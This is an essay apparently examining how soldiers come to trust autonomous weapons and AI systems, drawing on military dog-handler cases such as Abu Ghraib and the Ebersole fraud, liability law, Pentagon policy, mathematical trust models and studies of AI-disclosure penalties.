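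| Mock battles | 18 | Operated new systems by day and night over three weeks | 11 of them before and after training, then after platoon and company missions |
| Engineering event | 23 | Used a robot and AI planning software in platoon exercises | Before and after training, then after the exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | Dropped training rounds from drones or practised with an armed robot | Before and after training, then after use |

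The researchers also lived alongside soldiers for a month, with cameras and audio recorders on the soldiers' uniforms. In the virtual environment, they measured both how much soldiers relied on the weapons and what soldiers said about them. Measuring both is valuable because a soldier may praise a drone on a questionnaire and then refuse to move until someone has checked its report.

The laboratory wrote its own questionnaire because existing ones mostly came from studies of civilians. It asked soldiers to compare the AI with a "battle buddy" at tasks such as giving covering fire and not shooting their own side. When the researchers analysed which answers to the first version rose and fell together, they found four groups of questions. Three concerned whether the weapon follows the mission plan, whether it is dangerous, and how it compares with a soldier. The fourth contained positive questions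 about trust, but the answers ran in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected. Mezzacappa and colleagues conclude that this version may not measure trust clearly, and they blame some confusing questions that asked about two things at once.

Equipment failures also disrupted the trials. The live-fire drone trial ended when all three drones had broken. The armed robot malfunctioned, so only four of its six soldiers adjusted its sights and finished a round of practice. Mezzacappa and colleagues consider the drone failures important information about trust, but they were still analysing their data in 2025 and do not report whether trust rose or fell at any event.

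### Raising trust and making it accurate

Joint training can raise trust without making it much more accurate. Suppose a platoon expects a dog team to find 12 of 20 hidden charges, when it would really find 16. After two weeks of training together, the soldiers expect it to find 19. Their estimate is now off by three charges instead of four, but overestimating the team is more dangerous than underestimating it. A second platoon starts by expecting 19 and ends by expecting 16, so its trust has fallen but is now accurate. A questionnaire that measured only how much soldiers trusted the dog would record a success in the first platoon and a failure in the second.

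Exercises with dogs probably tend to raise trust, because trainers hide samples for the dogs to find. At one exercise before a deployment, a Marine platoon commander told DVIDS that watching the dogs detect explosive odours from their recent training "makes me confident that they can find threats when we get to Afghanistan". He had some reason for confidence, but he would have learned more from an exercise that included empty routes, unfamiliar mixtures and a few charges the dogs were likely to miss.

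Exercises with AI prototypes may lead soldiers to distrust a system. Soldiers who watched three prototype drones break have good reason to distrust them, but the manufacturer may fix the fault before the army buys any drones. If nobody tells the soldiers about the fix, their distrust will be out of date.

The Army laboratory's live-fire trial came close to testing whether trust was accurate. It split the 18 soldiers who worked with drones into three groups, and the drones succeeded more in some groups than in others. If trust is equally high in all three groups, the soldiers are not taking the drone's performance into account. If trust is highest where the drone did best, they are responding to what they saw, though they may still expect too much or too little of it.

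To find out, researchers could ask soldiers to forecast the result of each mission in an exercise beforehand, as in the blind test for liaisons, and compare the forecast with what happened. Soldiers might, for example, predict a drone's performance accurately over open ground but poorly among buildings.

The same exercise could help a unit judge its liaison. If the liaison warns that the drone will fail near power lines, the platoon can fly it there to check. After testing 20 of the liaison's warnings and reassurances, the soldiers would have their own record of how often the liaison was right. A Marine platoon could have kept the same kind of record for its mortarman during those six weeks in the desert.

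## Who answers when a dog team fails or does harm

Two American prosecutions show what accepting blame for a dog can mean in practice. In one, handlers went to trial over dogs that had done what the handlers wanted. In the other, a man was prosecuted for telling the government that the dogs he hired out could find bombs when they could not.

### The dog handlers at Abu Ghraib

Sergeant Michael Smith was a dog handler at Abu Ghraib, the American-run prison near Baghdad, in late 2003 and early 2004. The dogs were there mainly to deter escapes and riots. Smith had qualified at Lackland, where students learn to keep a dog fifteen feet from other people, or to muzzle it if they can't.

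The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces' *United States v. Smith* (2010) describes two incidents involving Smith, a dog handler. Around New Year, during the interrogation of detainee Ashraf Abdullah Al-Juhayshi, Smith let his unmuzzled dog bark in the man's face and pull a sandbag off his head with its teeth. On 13 January, another sergeant saw Smith and the dog, again unmuzzled and barking, in the doorway of a cell that held two screaming juveniles. Smith said soon afterwards that he and a friend were competing to frighten detainees into soiling themselves. Prosecutors charged him with maltreatment and with conspiring with another handler, Sergeant Santos Cardona.

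The U.S. Army's general rules gave dog handlers little guidance about prisoners. According to a summary of *Army Regulation 190-12* (1993), the regulation listed controlling prisoners of war among the uses of dogs but had no specific rules for it. It treated releasing a dog on someone suspected of a serious offence as the minimum force necessary when the alternative was to let the suspect escape or use deadly force. The American command in Iraq issued more specific policies in September and October 2003. Handlers had to keep dogs muzzled and under control at all times, and only the commander, Lieutenant General Sanchez, could approve their use in interrogations.

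In 2006 a court-martial convicted Smith of maltreatment, conspiracy, dereliction of duty and indecent acts. It sentenced him to 179 days' confinement, a bad-conduct discharge, demotion to the lowest rank and loss of some pay. The officer who reviewed the verdict cut the confinement to three months, and an Army appeals court later dismissed the dereliction and indecent acts charges. Prosecutors accused Cardona of making his dog bite one prisoner and harass another. A military jury sentenced him to 90 days' hard labour and a reduction in rank for letting his Belgian shepherd bark within inches of a detainee's face, according to OODA Loop (2006).

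Both men said they had been following orders. Cardona's lawyers argued that military police felt obliged to obey intelligence staff outside their chain of command. The lead prosecutor replied that the handlers "were doing their own thing for their own entertainment", according to Outside the Beltway's *Dog Handler Found Guilty of Abu Ghraib Abuse*.

Smith had some evidence for his defence, at least for the interrogation. A civilian interrogator had written in his notes that Colonel Thomas Pappas, who commanded the military intelligence brigade, had approved the use of dogs. The sergeant in charge of the cell block had then told Smith to use his dog on Al-Juhayshi. But the appeal judges found no evidence that anyone had told Smith to remove the muzzle or let the dog pull off the hood. They added that any such order would have been unlawful without Sanchez's approval. They also found no evidence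 of any order concerning the juveniles. Guards who heard the screams and did nothing may have condoned what Smith did, but that did not amount to an order.

Smith also argued that the detainees were not "subject to his orders", as victims must be for the offence of maltreatment. The judges pointed out that the prison's procedures required handlers to shout "stop" before releasing a dog, which makes sense only if detainees had to obey, and they upheld the convictions.

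A soldier who obeys an unlawful order has a defence unless he knew the order was unlawful or any person of ordinary sense would have known. The trial judge asked the jury to consider this defence for the interrogation, and the jury convicted Smith. That seems fair, because although a junior handler might not know which general has to approve an interrogation technique, Smith's course had taught him about distance and muzzles.

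The Army treated Pappas more leniently. It relieved him of his command, according to Dog Law Reporter, but did not court-martial him. He testified that he had thought he could approve the use of dogs himself and later learned he was wrong. The campaign group Human Rights First, in *Verdict in Abu Ghraib Dog Handler Case Expected Soon*, argued that the abuse did not originate with low-ranking soldiers. This is a good reason to think the Army was too lenient with senior officers, but a poor excuse for Smith. Pappas's mistake helps explain how dogs came to be in interrogation rooms, but not why Smith's dog had no muzzle or why Smith took it to the juveniles' cell.

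A federal appeals court eventually upheld a civil judgment against CACI, a contractor at the prison, and accepted that a corporation can be liable for this kind of abuse, according to Justia's *U.S. 4th Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries*.

### The dogs that missed 115 pounds of explosives

Russell Ebersole ran a Maryland company that hired out detection dogs and their handlers. After the attacks of September 2001, federal agencies urgently wanted dogs that could find bombs. Within a month Ebersole had teams at the State Department and the Federal Reserve Board in Washington, and early in 2002 he sent others to a tax centre in California.

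Ebersole won this work with false documents, according to the 4th Circuit's *United States v. Ebersole* (2005). Forged certificates described him as a certified instructor of bomb dog handlers. A former employee testified that she had helped him create test results and certifications for the dogs, some dated as far back as 1997. He claimed his training course lasted 303.5 hours, but his handlers said they had trained for at most a fraction of that. One of them, a 19-year-old kennel hand he posted to the Federal Reserve, testified that she never knew who to call if a dog found something.

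On 4 April 2002 the Federal Reserve ran a covert test. Three unmarked vehicles entered its parking garage carrying 50 pounds of dynamite, 50 pounds of TNT and 15 pounds of C-4, and three of Ebersole's dogs failed to detect any of it. Later that month, all six State Department dogs that took a standard odour test failed. The teams in California failed tests on four days. By then, Ebersole's dogs had been guarding the State Department for almost seven months.

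A jury convicted Ebersole of 25 counts of wire fraud and two of making false claims. The judge sentenced him to six and a half years in prison and ordered him to repay about $708,000. In 2005 the appeals court upheld the convictions but sent the case back for a new sentence, because most of the prison term depended on facts that the judge, not the jury, had found.

Ebersole argued that the judge should not have increased his sentence for recklessly risking death or injury, since nobody was hurt and nobody had shown that a terrorist brought in a bomb. The 4th Circuit disagreed, because the increase depends on risk rather than actual harm. This is a sensible way to treat an assurance about safety, because the people in those buildings were in more danger than they knew every day they relied on the dogs.

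The judges did reject a sentence increase for abusing a position of trust. The agencies had believed Ebersole, but all fraud victims believe the deceiver, and the increase requires something closer to a trustee's duty. The judges contrasted Ebersole with a contractor in an earlier case, whom the government had allowed to certify his own compliance with its orders. An AI liaison whose word the army accepts without any outside check would be more like that contractor than like Ebersole.

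### Answering for a use and answering for an assurance

Smith answered for how he used a dog under his control, while Ebersole answered for the assurances he gave other people about his dogs. Nobody needed to show that Smith's dog was badly trained, and Ebersole would have been guilty even if all his dogs had been gentle.

If Ebersole had honestly believed in his dogs, he would still have lost his contracts when they failed, but he would not have committed fraud, which requires a lie. A military handler who honestly believes in a dog that fails can expect retraining and perhaps the dog's decertification. The threat of prosecution may deter lies, but the agencies discovered that the dogs were useless by testing them, before the prosecution.

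Someone who gives an honest assurance carelessly falls between the liar and the unlucky expert. For example, a liaison who has never watched a drone fly near a farm might tell a platoon that the drone can distinguish tractors from tanks. An army could reasonably discipline the liaison for this, even though it isn't fraud. To do so fairly, the army would have to say in advance what a liaison must check before giving an assurance.

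One person may both vouch for a system and decide whether to use it, as the liaison in Wood's proposal does, but in other units these jobs may be separate. Suppose a liaison says that a drone works in rain, a lieutenant launches it in a storm, and it hits a farmhouse. An investigator needs to know what the liaison knew about rain, whether the briefing mentioned storms, and whether the lieutenant went beyond the briefing. If nobody wrote the briefing down, each can blame the other. A signed statement of the conditions in which the liaison expects the drone to fail would answer many of these questions.

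### Why the law can blame a handler

It was fair to blame Smith because he knew his dog, could hold it back, and had learned the rules before he broke them. The case against him would have been weaker if any one of these had been missing. A guard who had never worked with dogs might not have known how close was too close. A handler whose leash snapped would have had less control, and a handler who had never been told about muzzles could have pleaded ignorance.

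An old legal rule about dangerous animals also depends on knowledge. Feldman, Dant and Dreany (2024), in *War Elephants*, compare AI operators with animal handlers and cite the principle of scienter (Latin for "knowingly"), which makes an owner or handler legally responsible if an animal known to be dangerous injures someone. Under traditional common law, courts presume this knowledge for a wild animal such as a tiger, but for a dog the victim must show that the keeper knew this particular dog was dangerous. The keeper is then liable even if he took care. The rule determines who pays compensation, so it can be stricter than a rule for punishing people.

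Applied to AI, the rule for dogs would favor liaisons who don't test their systems. A liaison who tests a system 1,000 times and learns that it mistakes ambulances for army trucks at dusk would be liable for that mistake, while one who never tests it would not. The rule for tigers removes the advantage of ignorance, because keepers are liable whether or not they knew of the danger. It would suit the government that buys a weapon and can afford to compensate its victims, but would be harsh on a liaison, who probably had no say in the purchase.

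The fairness of blaming a liaison also depends on whether anyone can stop the system once it starts.

| Condition for blame | Smith and his dog | Liaison for a system that people can stop | Liaison for a weapon beyond recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of its behaviour | Handler training and work with the dog | Practice with the current version | Practice with the current version, but perhaps not in similar conditions |
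| Power to restrain it | Leash, muzzle and commands | A veto or off switch, if there is time to use it | Refusing to launch |
| A rule known beforehand | Fifteen feet or a muzzle | Written limits on where and when to use it | Written limits, applied to a forecast of what it will meet |

If a weapon can't be recalled after launch, the liaison can fairly answer for agreeing to the launch and for what he or she said beforehand. Blaming the liaison for each thing the weapon does afterward would be like blaming Smith for something his dog did after another soldier had taken it away.

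An enemy may also interfere with the system. Feldman and colleagues describe a 1023 campaign in which saboteurs drugged the drinking water of an army's war elephants. The elephants rampaged through the camp until their drivers regained enough control to lead them into the forest. Blaming the drivers for the rampage would be unfair, but whoever was guarding the water might have been at fault. Similarly, if an enemy corrupts a drone's software, investigators should look first at the people responsible for its security.

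### Crootof on borrowing the law of animals

Crootof, the legal scholar who pointed out that training in the law of war assumes common sense, is wary of borrowing rules in this way. Her 2018 article compares autonomous weapons with ordinary weapons, human combatants, child soldiers and animal combatants. She accepts that such comparisons can help lawyers apply existing law to a new technology instead of leaving it unregulated, but she argues that each one gets a legally important feature wrong. Treating an autonomous weapon as an ordinary weapon understates its ability to act independently, while the other three comparisons overstate it.

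Overstating a machine's independence could hide human fault in a trial. A handler whose dog bites a bystander can say that the dog disobeyed, and a court may believe it, because dogs do have wills of their own. If a drone operator makes the same excuse, the supposed disobedience may only be a software fault that someone should have fixed.

Crootof also objects that all these comparisons encourage people to imagine a weapon with a single body. An autonomous weapon might instead be software running on many machines at once, and a rule about one animal and its keeper would not establish who the software's keeper is. She concludes that states need new laws designed for these weapons.

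She is right that nobody should apply dog law to drones unchanged. But the three conditions are still useful, because they aren't specific to animals. When a driver's brakes fail, courts similarly ask whether he knew about the fault, whether he could have stopped, and whether he was breaking a rule.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

Suppose an autonomous weapon attacks a bus full of civilians, even though it passed its tests, the liaison briefed the unit honestly, and the commander launched it within its limits. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can fairly be blamed because a machine chose the act. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create this gap because neither their makers nor their operators can fully predict them. In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons, arguing that it would be unfair to blame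 the programmers or the commander for a choice they could not control, and that punishing a machine makes no sense.

Wood thinks that handlers close this gap, because an informed person has always decided whether to let the system attack. A related article, *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, supports part of this view by arguing that reliability depends on the user as well as the machine, just as a dog may be predictable to its owner but not to a stranger.

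The article's best example is a missile that homes in on the strongest radio source in front of it and cannot distinguish a military transmitter from a civilian one. If someone fires it where both are operating and it destroys the civilian one, the missile has done what an informed user would expect, so the person who fired it there is at fault.

Wood's solution works for mistakes like this one, which a competent liaison can foresee, but less well for the bus. The people who tested and approved the weapon should answer for the problem if better testing would have revealed it. If no reasonable test would have revealed it, a liaison would be close to the harm but not at fault for it.

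But somebody did decide to accept the risk. Suppose tests show that the weapon attacks a wrong target in one launch out of 1,000, and a commander plans 200 launches. If the launches are independent, the chance of at least one wrong attack is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. It is fair to hold the commander and the officials who approved the weapon responsible for accepting that chance, whether or not a wrong attack happens. The liaison who reported the error rate honestly has done nothing wrong. Holding those who accepted the risk responsible fills part of the gap, but only when someone knew the risk or should have known it.

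When people look for someone to blame anyway, they may blame a person who had little control over the automated system that failed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and here the person absorbs the blame, which protects the system and its makers. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although automation had left them with little practice for the situation they suddenly faced.

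Smith controlled his dog, so he was not in a moral crumple zone. Even so, the handlers at Abu Ghraib received heavier punishment than the colonel. If armies tend to punish the person nearest the harm, a liaison with little control could be punished unfairly. A liaison who supervises 30 drones, each asking permission to attack every ten minutes, would receive 180 requests an hour, or one every 20 seconds. When a drone hits the wrong house, the log will show that the liaison approved the attack but not that the liaison had no time to check the target.

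Unfair blame would also make the liaison's advice less useful. The threat of blame encourages care only if careful people can usually avoid it. A liaison who expects punishment for every failure, foreseeable or not, gains little by studying the system more closely. The safest course for that liaison is to advise against every launch, and a unit learns nothing from a warning it hears every time. An army should therefore punish liaisons for lying, skipping checks and ignoring known limits, and protect those who were careful but wrong.

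### What the Pentagon requires of commanders and operators

American policy on autonomous weapons is in Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced one from 2012 and was still the governing policy in the summer of 2026. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also gives people several duties:

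- Anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.
- Combatant commanders, who run American operations in a region or field, must use each weapon in a way that fits its design, testing, approval and operator training.
- The armed services must certify that operators have been trained in what the weapon can do and how to use it. They must also review that training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the weapon's limits in realistic conditions.

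Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use in the field. The exceptions include weapons that defend bases or vehicles against incoming attacks under an operator's supervision. A weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings differ substantially from those approved. The deputy secretary of defence can waive these reviews for urgent military need.

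The policy partly meets the three conditions for blame. Operators must have training, so they should know something about the weapon, but the directive does not require a test of whether they can predict its failures. Their power to restrain the weapon varies. The Department of Defense allows autonomous weapons that an operator can stop before they do unacceptable damage, and it also allows autonomous weapons without that safeguard. With the second kind, an operator's main chance to exercise judgement may come before launch.

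The rule is vague. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for repeating its 2012 phrase about human judgement without clarifying it. Smith's instructors had given him a distance in feet, but neither an operator nor a court has a comparable number for how much judgement is appropriate. The directive also does not settle who answers if everyone does their duty and the weapon still kills the wrong people.

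A Senate committee tried to be more precise in June 2026, when it approved a draft defence bill that would require weapons to allow "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control if it failed. This would give them much more of the power Smith had over his dog.

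The bill would also require records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, and a central store of reports on failures and near misses. Investigators could then check whether a drone had made the same mistake before and whether the liaison had access to the report. The Pentagon's operational testing office would be responsible for making sure that the weapons work in realistic conditions. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

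## Measuring how trust in a machine passes from person to person

A liaison who can be punished for a careless assurance has good reason to be careful, but the soldiers who hear the assurance must still decide how much to believe. They may doubt the system, the liaison or both. In *Subjective Logic*, the computer scientist Audun Jøsang (2013) proposes rules people could use to keep these doubts separate and then combine them. Other researchers have measured how trust actually changes when someone recommends a machine or admits to using one.

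### Discounting a liaison's advice

Jøsang expresses an opinion as three numbers that add up to one. Belief is how far the evidence supports a statement, disbelief is how far the evidence counts against it, and uncertainty is the remainder. A single probability leaves out the uncertainty. Someone who has seen a drone succeed in 500 of 1,000 flights and someone who has never seen it fly might both put its chance of success at 50%. In subjective logic, the first person's opinion is close to (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the second person's is (0, 0, 1).

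Suppose a unit's opinion of its liaison's advice is (0.9, 0, 0.1). The unit has seen a lot of good advice and no bad advice, but hasn't known the liaison for long. The liaison's opinion that the system will work is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). To work out what the unit should think of the system, Jøsang discounts the liaison's opinion by the unit's opinion of the liaison:

| Unit's opinion of the system | Rule | Result |
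|---|---|---|
| Belief | belief in liaison × liaison's belief | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| Disbelief | belief in liaison × liaison's disbelief | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| Uncertainty | disbelief in liaison + uncertainty about liaison + (belief in liaison × liaison's uncertainty) | 0 + 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.19 |

The uncertainty has nearly doubled. An opinion can also be expressed as an amount of evidence. Under the usual conversion, uncertainty equals 2/(n + 2), where n is the number of trials. The liaison's opinion is equivalent to seeing 18 trials, with 16 successes and two failures. The unit's opinion is equivalent to about eight and a half trials, so even a highly trusted liaison passes on less than half of the evidence.

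The estimate hardly changes. Jøsang calculates a single probability by adding a share of the uncertainty to the belief. The size of that share depends on how likely success seemed before there was any evidence. If that likelihood was 50%, the liaison expects the system to work 85% of the time and the unit expects about 82%. A soldier who asks only for the percentage would not learn about most of what was lost between the liaison and the unit.

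More evidence is lost with each retelling. If a sergeant repeats the unit's opinion to another platoon, which trusts him as much as the unit trusts its liaison, the platoon should hold the opinion (0.648, 0.081, 0.271), equivalent to a little over five trials.

Under Jøsang's rule above, the unit learns almost nothing from an adviser it distrusts. In his example, a listener whose opinion of an adviser is (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) hears a favourable opinion of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and ends up with (0.08, 0.01, 0.91), which is almost entirely uncertainty. This rule suits a liaison who is incompetent. Jøsang offers another for advisers who consistently recommend the opposite of what they believe, but he warns against using it without good reason to think they are doing so.

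A stranger's recommendation is harder to weigh. Jøsang imagines a visitor to a town known for its honest citizens, who asks the first person he meets to recommend a car mechanic. The basic rule would leave the visitor completely uncertain about the mechanic, so Jøsang gives a version that takes the town's reputation into account. Under that version, if 99% of citizens give good advice, the visitor can be almost sure about the mechanic. Jøsang finds this uncomfortable too, because the visitor is then nearly certain without any evidence about the person who gave the advice. A platoon that borrows a liaison may be in the visitor's position, knowing the reputation of liaisons in general but nothing about this one.

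*Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment* (2013) discusses a simpler rule that discounts reassurances but not warnings. If a source is certain that a statement is false, the listener becomes certain that it's false too, however little the listener trusts the source. The paper treats this as a flaw. An army might see some merit in it, because ignoring a correct warning can be much worse than heeding a false one. But a liaison with a grudge against a drone could get it grounded just by claiming to be certain that it was unsafe.

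These rules give different answers, and nobody has shown that any of them is correct. Jøsang, Ivanovska and Muller (2015), in *Trust Revision for Conflicting Sources*, acknowledge that no benchmark exists for validating them. The rules are still in use, and *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) includes the discounting rule among current models. For a unit, the exact numbers probably matter less than the habit of asking how much evidence the liaison has, as well as what the liaison concludes from it.

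### Two liaisons who saw the same test

Suppose a second liaison, whom the unit trusts just as much, gives the same opinion of the system. If the two liaisons tested it separately, Jøsang adds their evidence together. For opinions with beliefs *b*₁ and *b*₂ and uncertainties *u*₁ and *u*₂, the combined values are:

belief = (*b*₁*u*₂ + *b*₂*u*₁) / (*u*₁ + *u*₂ − *u*₁*u*₂)

uncertainty = *u*₁*u*₂ / (*u*₁ + *u*₂ − *u*₁*u*₂)

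Disbelief follows the same formula as belief. Two discounted opinions of (0.72, 0.09, 0.19) combine into (0.796, 0.099, 0.105), and the unit now has the equivalent of 17 trials.

If both liaisons watched the same test, Jøsang averages their evidence instead, and the unit's opinion stays at (0.72, 0.09, 0.19). Jøsang and colleagues compare this to a jury, where adding jurors doesn't make the verdict more certain because they all heard the same evidence.

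The error from adding witnesses' evidence when it should be averaged grows with the number of witnesses. If ten liaisons watched the same 18 trials and the unit treated them as independent, it would act as if it had evidence from about 85 trials, although only 18 took place. If the drone did well because there was no fog that day, all ten liaisons would make the same mistake.

Averaging probably errs slightly in the other direction. Some of the unit's doubt was about the liaison, and a second eyewitness who gives the same account makes it less likely that the first misread the test or lied about it. This could bring the unit closer to (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the opinion that the test itself supports, but no number of eyewitnesses should take it past that. Jøsang mentions a hybrid rule for evidence that is partly shared.

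Disagreement between the two liaisons would also be informative. If they watched the same 18 trials and reached opposite opinions, at least one of them misjudged the system, and averaging their opinions would hide the error. Jøsang and colleagues propose that a listener who gets sharply conflicting advice should trust the advisers less before combining what they say.

A commander whose liaisons all agree about a system should ask where and when each of them tested it. If they all attended the same demonstration by the manufacturer, their agreement is roughly as informative as one liaison's report. Their reports are closer to independent if they flew the drone in different months and different weather.

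### How a teammate's rating changes trust

Guo, Yang and Shi (2023) developed the Trust Inference and Propagation (TIP) model in *Enabling Team of Teams* to find out how people combine their own experience with a teammate's. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) describes it as the first mathematical framework for teams of several people and several robots.

The model represents a person's trust in a robot as a beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Good experiences increase α, and bad ones increase β. The person's expected trust is *m* = α / (α + β). When α and β are both large, the curve is narrow and new experiences hardly move it.

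After working with the robot, the person updates both numbers according to its performance *p*, which runs from 0 to 1:

α increases by *s* × *p*

β increases by *f* × (1 − *p*)

The weights *s* and *f* can differ, so the model allows for people who lose trust after a failure faster than they gain it after a success.

When a teammate reports a level of trust *r* in the robot, the person compares it with *m*. The update also depends on *t*, the person's trust in the teammate:

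if *r* is higher than *m*, α increases by *ŝ* × *t* × (*r* − *m*)

if *r* is lower than *m*, β increases by *f̂* × *t* × (*m* − *r*)

Suppose a soldier has α = 6 and β = 4, so the soldier's trust in a drone is 0.60. All four weights are 10, and the soldier's trust in the liaison is 0.8. If the liaison reports a trust of 0.9, α rises by 10 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 2.4, and the soldier's trust in the drone rises to 0.68. If the soldier had instead spent a session watching the drone get nine sites in ten right, it would have risen to 0.75.

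Guo and colleagues tested the model on 15 pairs of people. Each pair completed 15 sessions of a search and detection task with two drones. *TIP* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the model's estimates typically differed from people's own ratings by 0.057 for one drone and 0.082 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that used only direct experience had larger gaps, of 0.085 and 0.107. Including teammates' reports therefore reduced the error by about a third for one drone and a quarter for the other.

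This is reasonable evidence that people's trust in a machine responds to what their teammates think of it. Some of the improvement may come from the two extra weights, *ŝ* and *f̂*, since a model with more numbers to adjust can usually fit the data better. The model also relies on teammates reporting their trust truthfully, which is a safe assumption when two volunteers have no reason to mislead each other, but less safe when a liaison's career depends on the drone.

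In subjective logic, an independent witness who agrees with the unit makes it more certain, but in the TIP model, a teammate whose trust equals the soldier's own changes nothing, because *r* − *m* is zero.

They also differ on repetition. If the liaison in the example gives the same rating of 0.9 twice more, the soldier's trust rises from 0.68 to 0.72 and then to 0.74, although nobody has seen the drone fly again. Under Jøsang's averaging rule, repeating the same evidence would add nothing. Guo and colleagues did not set out to test repetition, so people may be less swayed by it than the equations predict. Still, a platoon that hears the same praise at every briefing has reason to ask whether it is based on new evidence.

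### When using AI costs a person trust

In both models, the liaison's standing affects the unit's trust in the machine, but the machine does not affect the liaison's standing. Experiments on people who admit to using AI suggest that it can.

Schilke and Reimann (2025) found in *The transparency dilemma* that people trust someone less after learning that the person used AI. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people (*Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility*, 2025). According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students trusted a professor 16% less if he used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less if its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less.

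Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use still reduced trust when they changed the wording of the disclosure, when disclosure was mandatory, and when people already knew about the AI. The effect was smaller among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, but it did not disappear. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI work makes people trust you less* adds that people who keep quiet about using AI are trusted even less if someone else exposes it.

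In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann repeated the finding and looked more closely at its causes. They analysed written interviews, then ran an experiment with short fictional scenarios and a replication. Their results fit a chain of judgements in which people see the use of AI as untypical of how the job is done, so they think the person is less committed to the work, then that the work is less authentic, and finally they trust the person less.

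These replications come from the same two researchers, so independent tests would be more convincing. Results were more mixed in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), which varied how much detail news readers got about the use of AI. Not every disclosure lowered their trust, but the study measured trust in the news content, which may respond differently from trust in a person.

Doctors seem to face a similar penalty. In January 2025, Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde showed 1,276 American adults fictitious advertisements for a family doctor. Some did not mention AI, while others said the doctor used it for diagnosis, treatment or administration. Participants rated the doctor on five-point scales, according to HealthDay's *Survey reveals public has negative perceptions of physicians using AI* (2025). Medical Economics' *Patients trust physicians less when they mention AI, study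 shows* reports that every mention of AI lowered the doctor's ratings for competence, trustworthiness and empathy, and made people less willing to book an appointment.

The result for administration is the most surprising, because software that handles a doctor's paperwork has little to do with whether the doctor can recognise pneumonia. People may have been reacting to the mention of AI more than to any particular risk. The researchers consider even small losses of trust important because so many doctors are starting to use AI. In AlphaGalileo's *Reservations about physicians who use artificial intelligence*, they advise doctors to explain the benefits, such as more time for patients.

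In another survey, American adults were more willing to trust and choose medical AI when a clinician was present, according to the University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*. Official approval, certification and better performance also helped. The survey is compatible with the apparently opposite result from Reis and colleagues, because it compared AI with and without a clinician, while they compared a doctor with and without AI. A doctor could make patients more comfortable with an AI system yet still lose some of their trust by using it.

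For a liaison, such a loss would also weaken the recommendation. Suppose that vouching for a drone lowers the unit's belief in the liaison's advice by a fifth, from 0.9 to 0.72, and the difference becomes uncertainty. Under Jøsang's discounting rule, the unit's belief in the drone would fall from 0.72 to 0.58. (A drop of 20% on a questionnaire need not mean a drop of 20% in how much weight people give to someone's advice, so this is only an illustration.)

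The penalty may well be smaller for liaisons than for designers and professors. Schilke and Reimann's explanation depends on people expecting a human to do the work, and nobody expects a liaison to do the drone's work, just as nobody expects a handler to do the dog's sniffing. But people in their experiments who already knew about the AI use still lost trust when the user disclosed it, so a clear job description might not be enough to avoid the penalty. A liaison who used a chatbot to write the drone's reliability report would probably face the full penalty.

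### Why a mistaken rating can last

A change in trust in these experiments doesn't show that the machine is better or worse than people thought. The doctors in Reis and colleagues' study were fictional, so the study could not test whether those who used AI made more mistakes. Guo and colleagues measured how closely their model matched people's trust ratings, and a model can match a rating perfectly even when the rating is wrong. If a participant rates their trust in a drone at 0.9 and the drone is right 60% of the time, a model that predicts 0.9 has no error.

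Under the TIP equations, a liaison could keep a unit's trust too high indefinitely. Suppose the soldier from the earlier example watches a drone that gets 60% of sites right. With equal weights for success and failure, direct experience alone would bring the soldier's trust to 0.60 and keep it there. But if a liaison reports a trust of 0.9 after every session, the soldier's trust settles at about 0.66, however many sessions the soldier watches. A wrongly pessimistic liaison would hold it too low in the same way.

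Unlike this soldier, many of the people who must trust the drone will not see it at work. Tom Gaines and Amanda Mercier, who work for a US special forces command, point out in an article for the Modern War Institute that leaders and neighbouring units also have to trust a team of people and machines. In the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee of experts judged that trust depends partly on reputation, including gossip, and that reputation may matter more as AI systems become more autonomous.

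Gossip rarely includes the number of trials. By the time a liaison's opinion has passed through a sergeant and a company commander to a battalion headquarters, it should be much less certain, but people can easily repeat "the drone works" without adding any doubt. The officers at headquarters may decide where the drone goes without ever seeing it fail. A written rating that included the number of trials, their dates and the conditions would preserve more of the evidence, and would let the officers notice when three enthusiastic reports all came from the same afternoon.

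## Nurses who spoke for a sepsis prediction system

In November 2018, Duke University Hospital in North Carolina gave a small team of nurses a job much like a liaison's. A system called Sepsis Watch used a deep learning model to predict which emergency department patients were about to develop sepsis, and the nurses phoned those patients' doctors. Sepsis, an abnormal inflammatory response to infection, can shut down the organs and is the leading cause of death among hospital inpatients in the United States. Doctors can treat it if they catch it early, but they can easily mistake its first signs for something else.

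### What the model took in and put out

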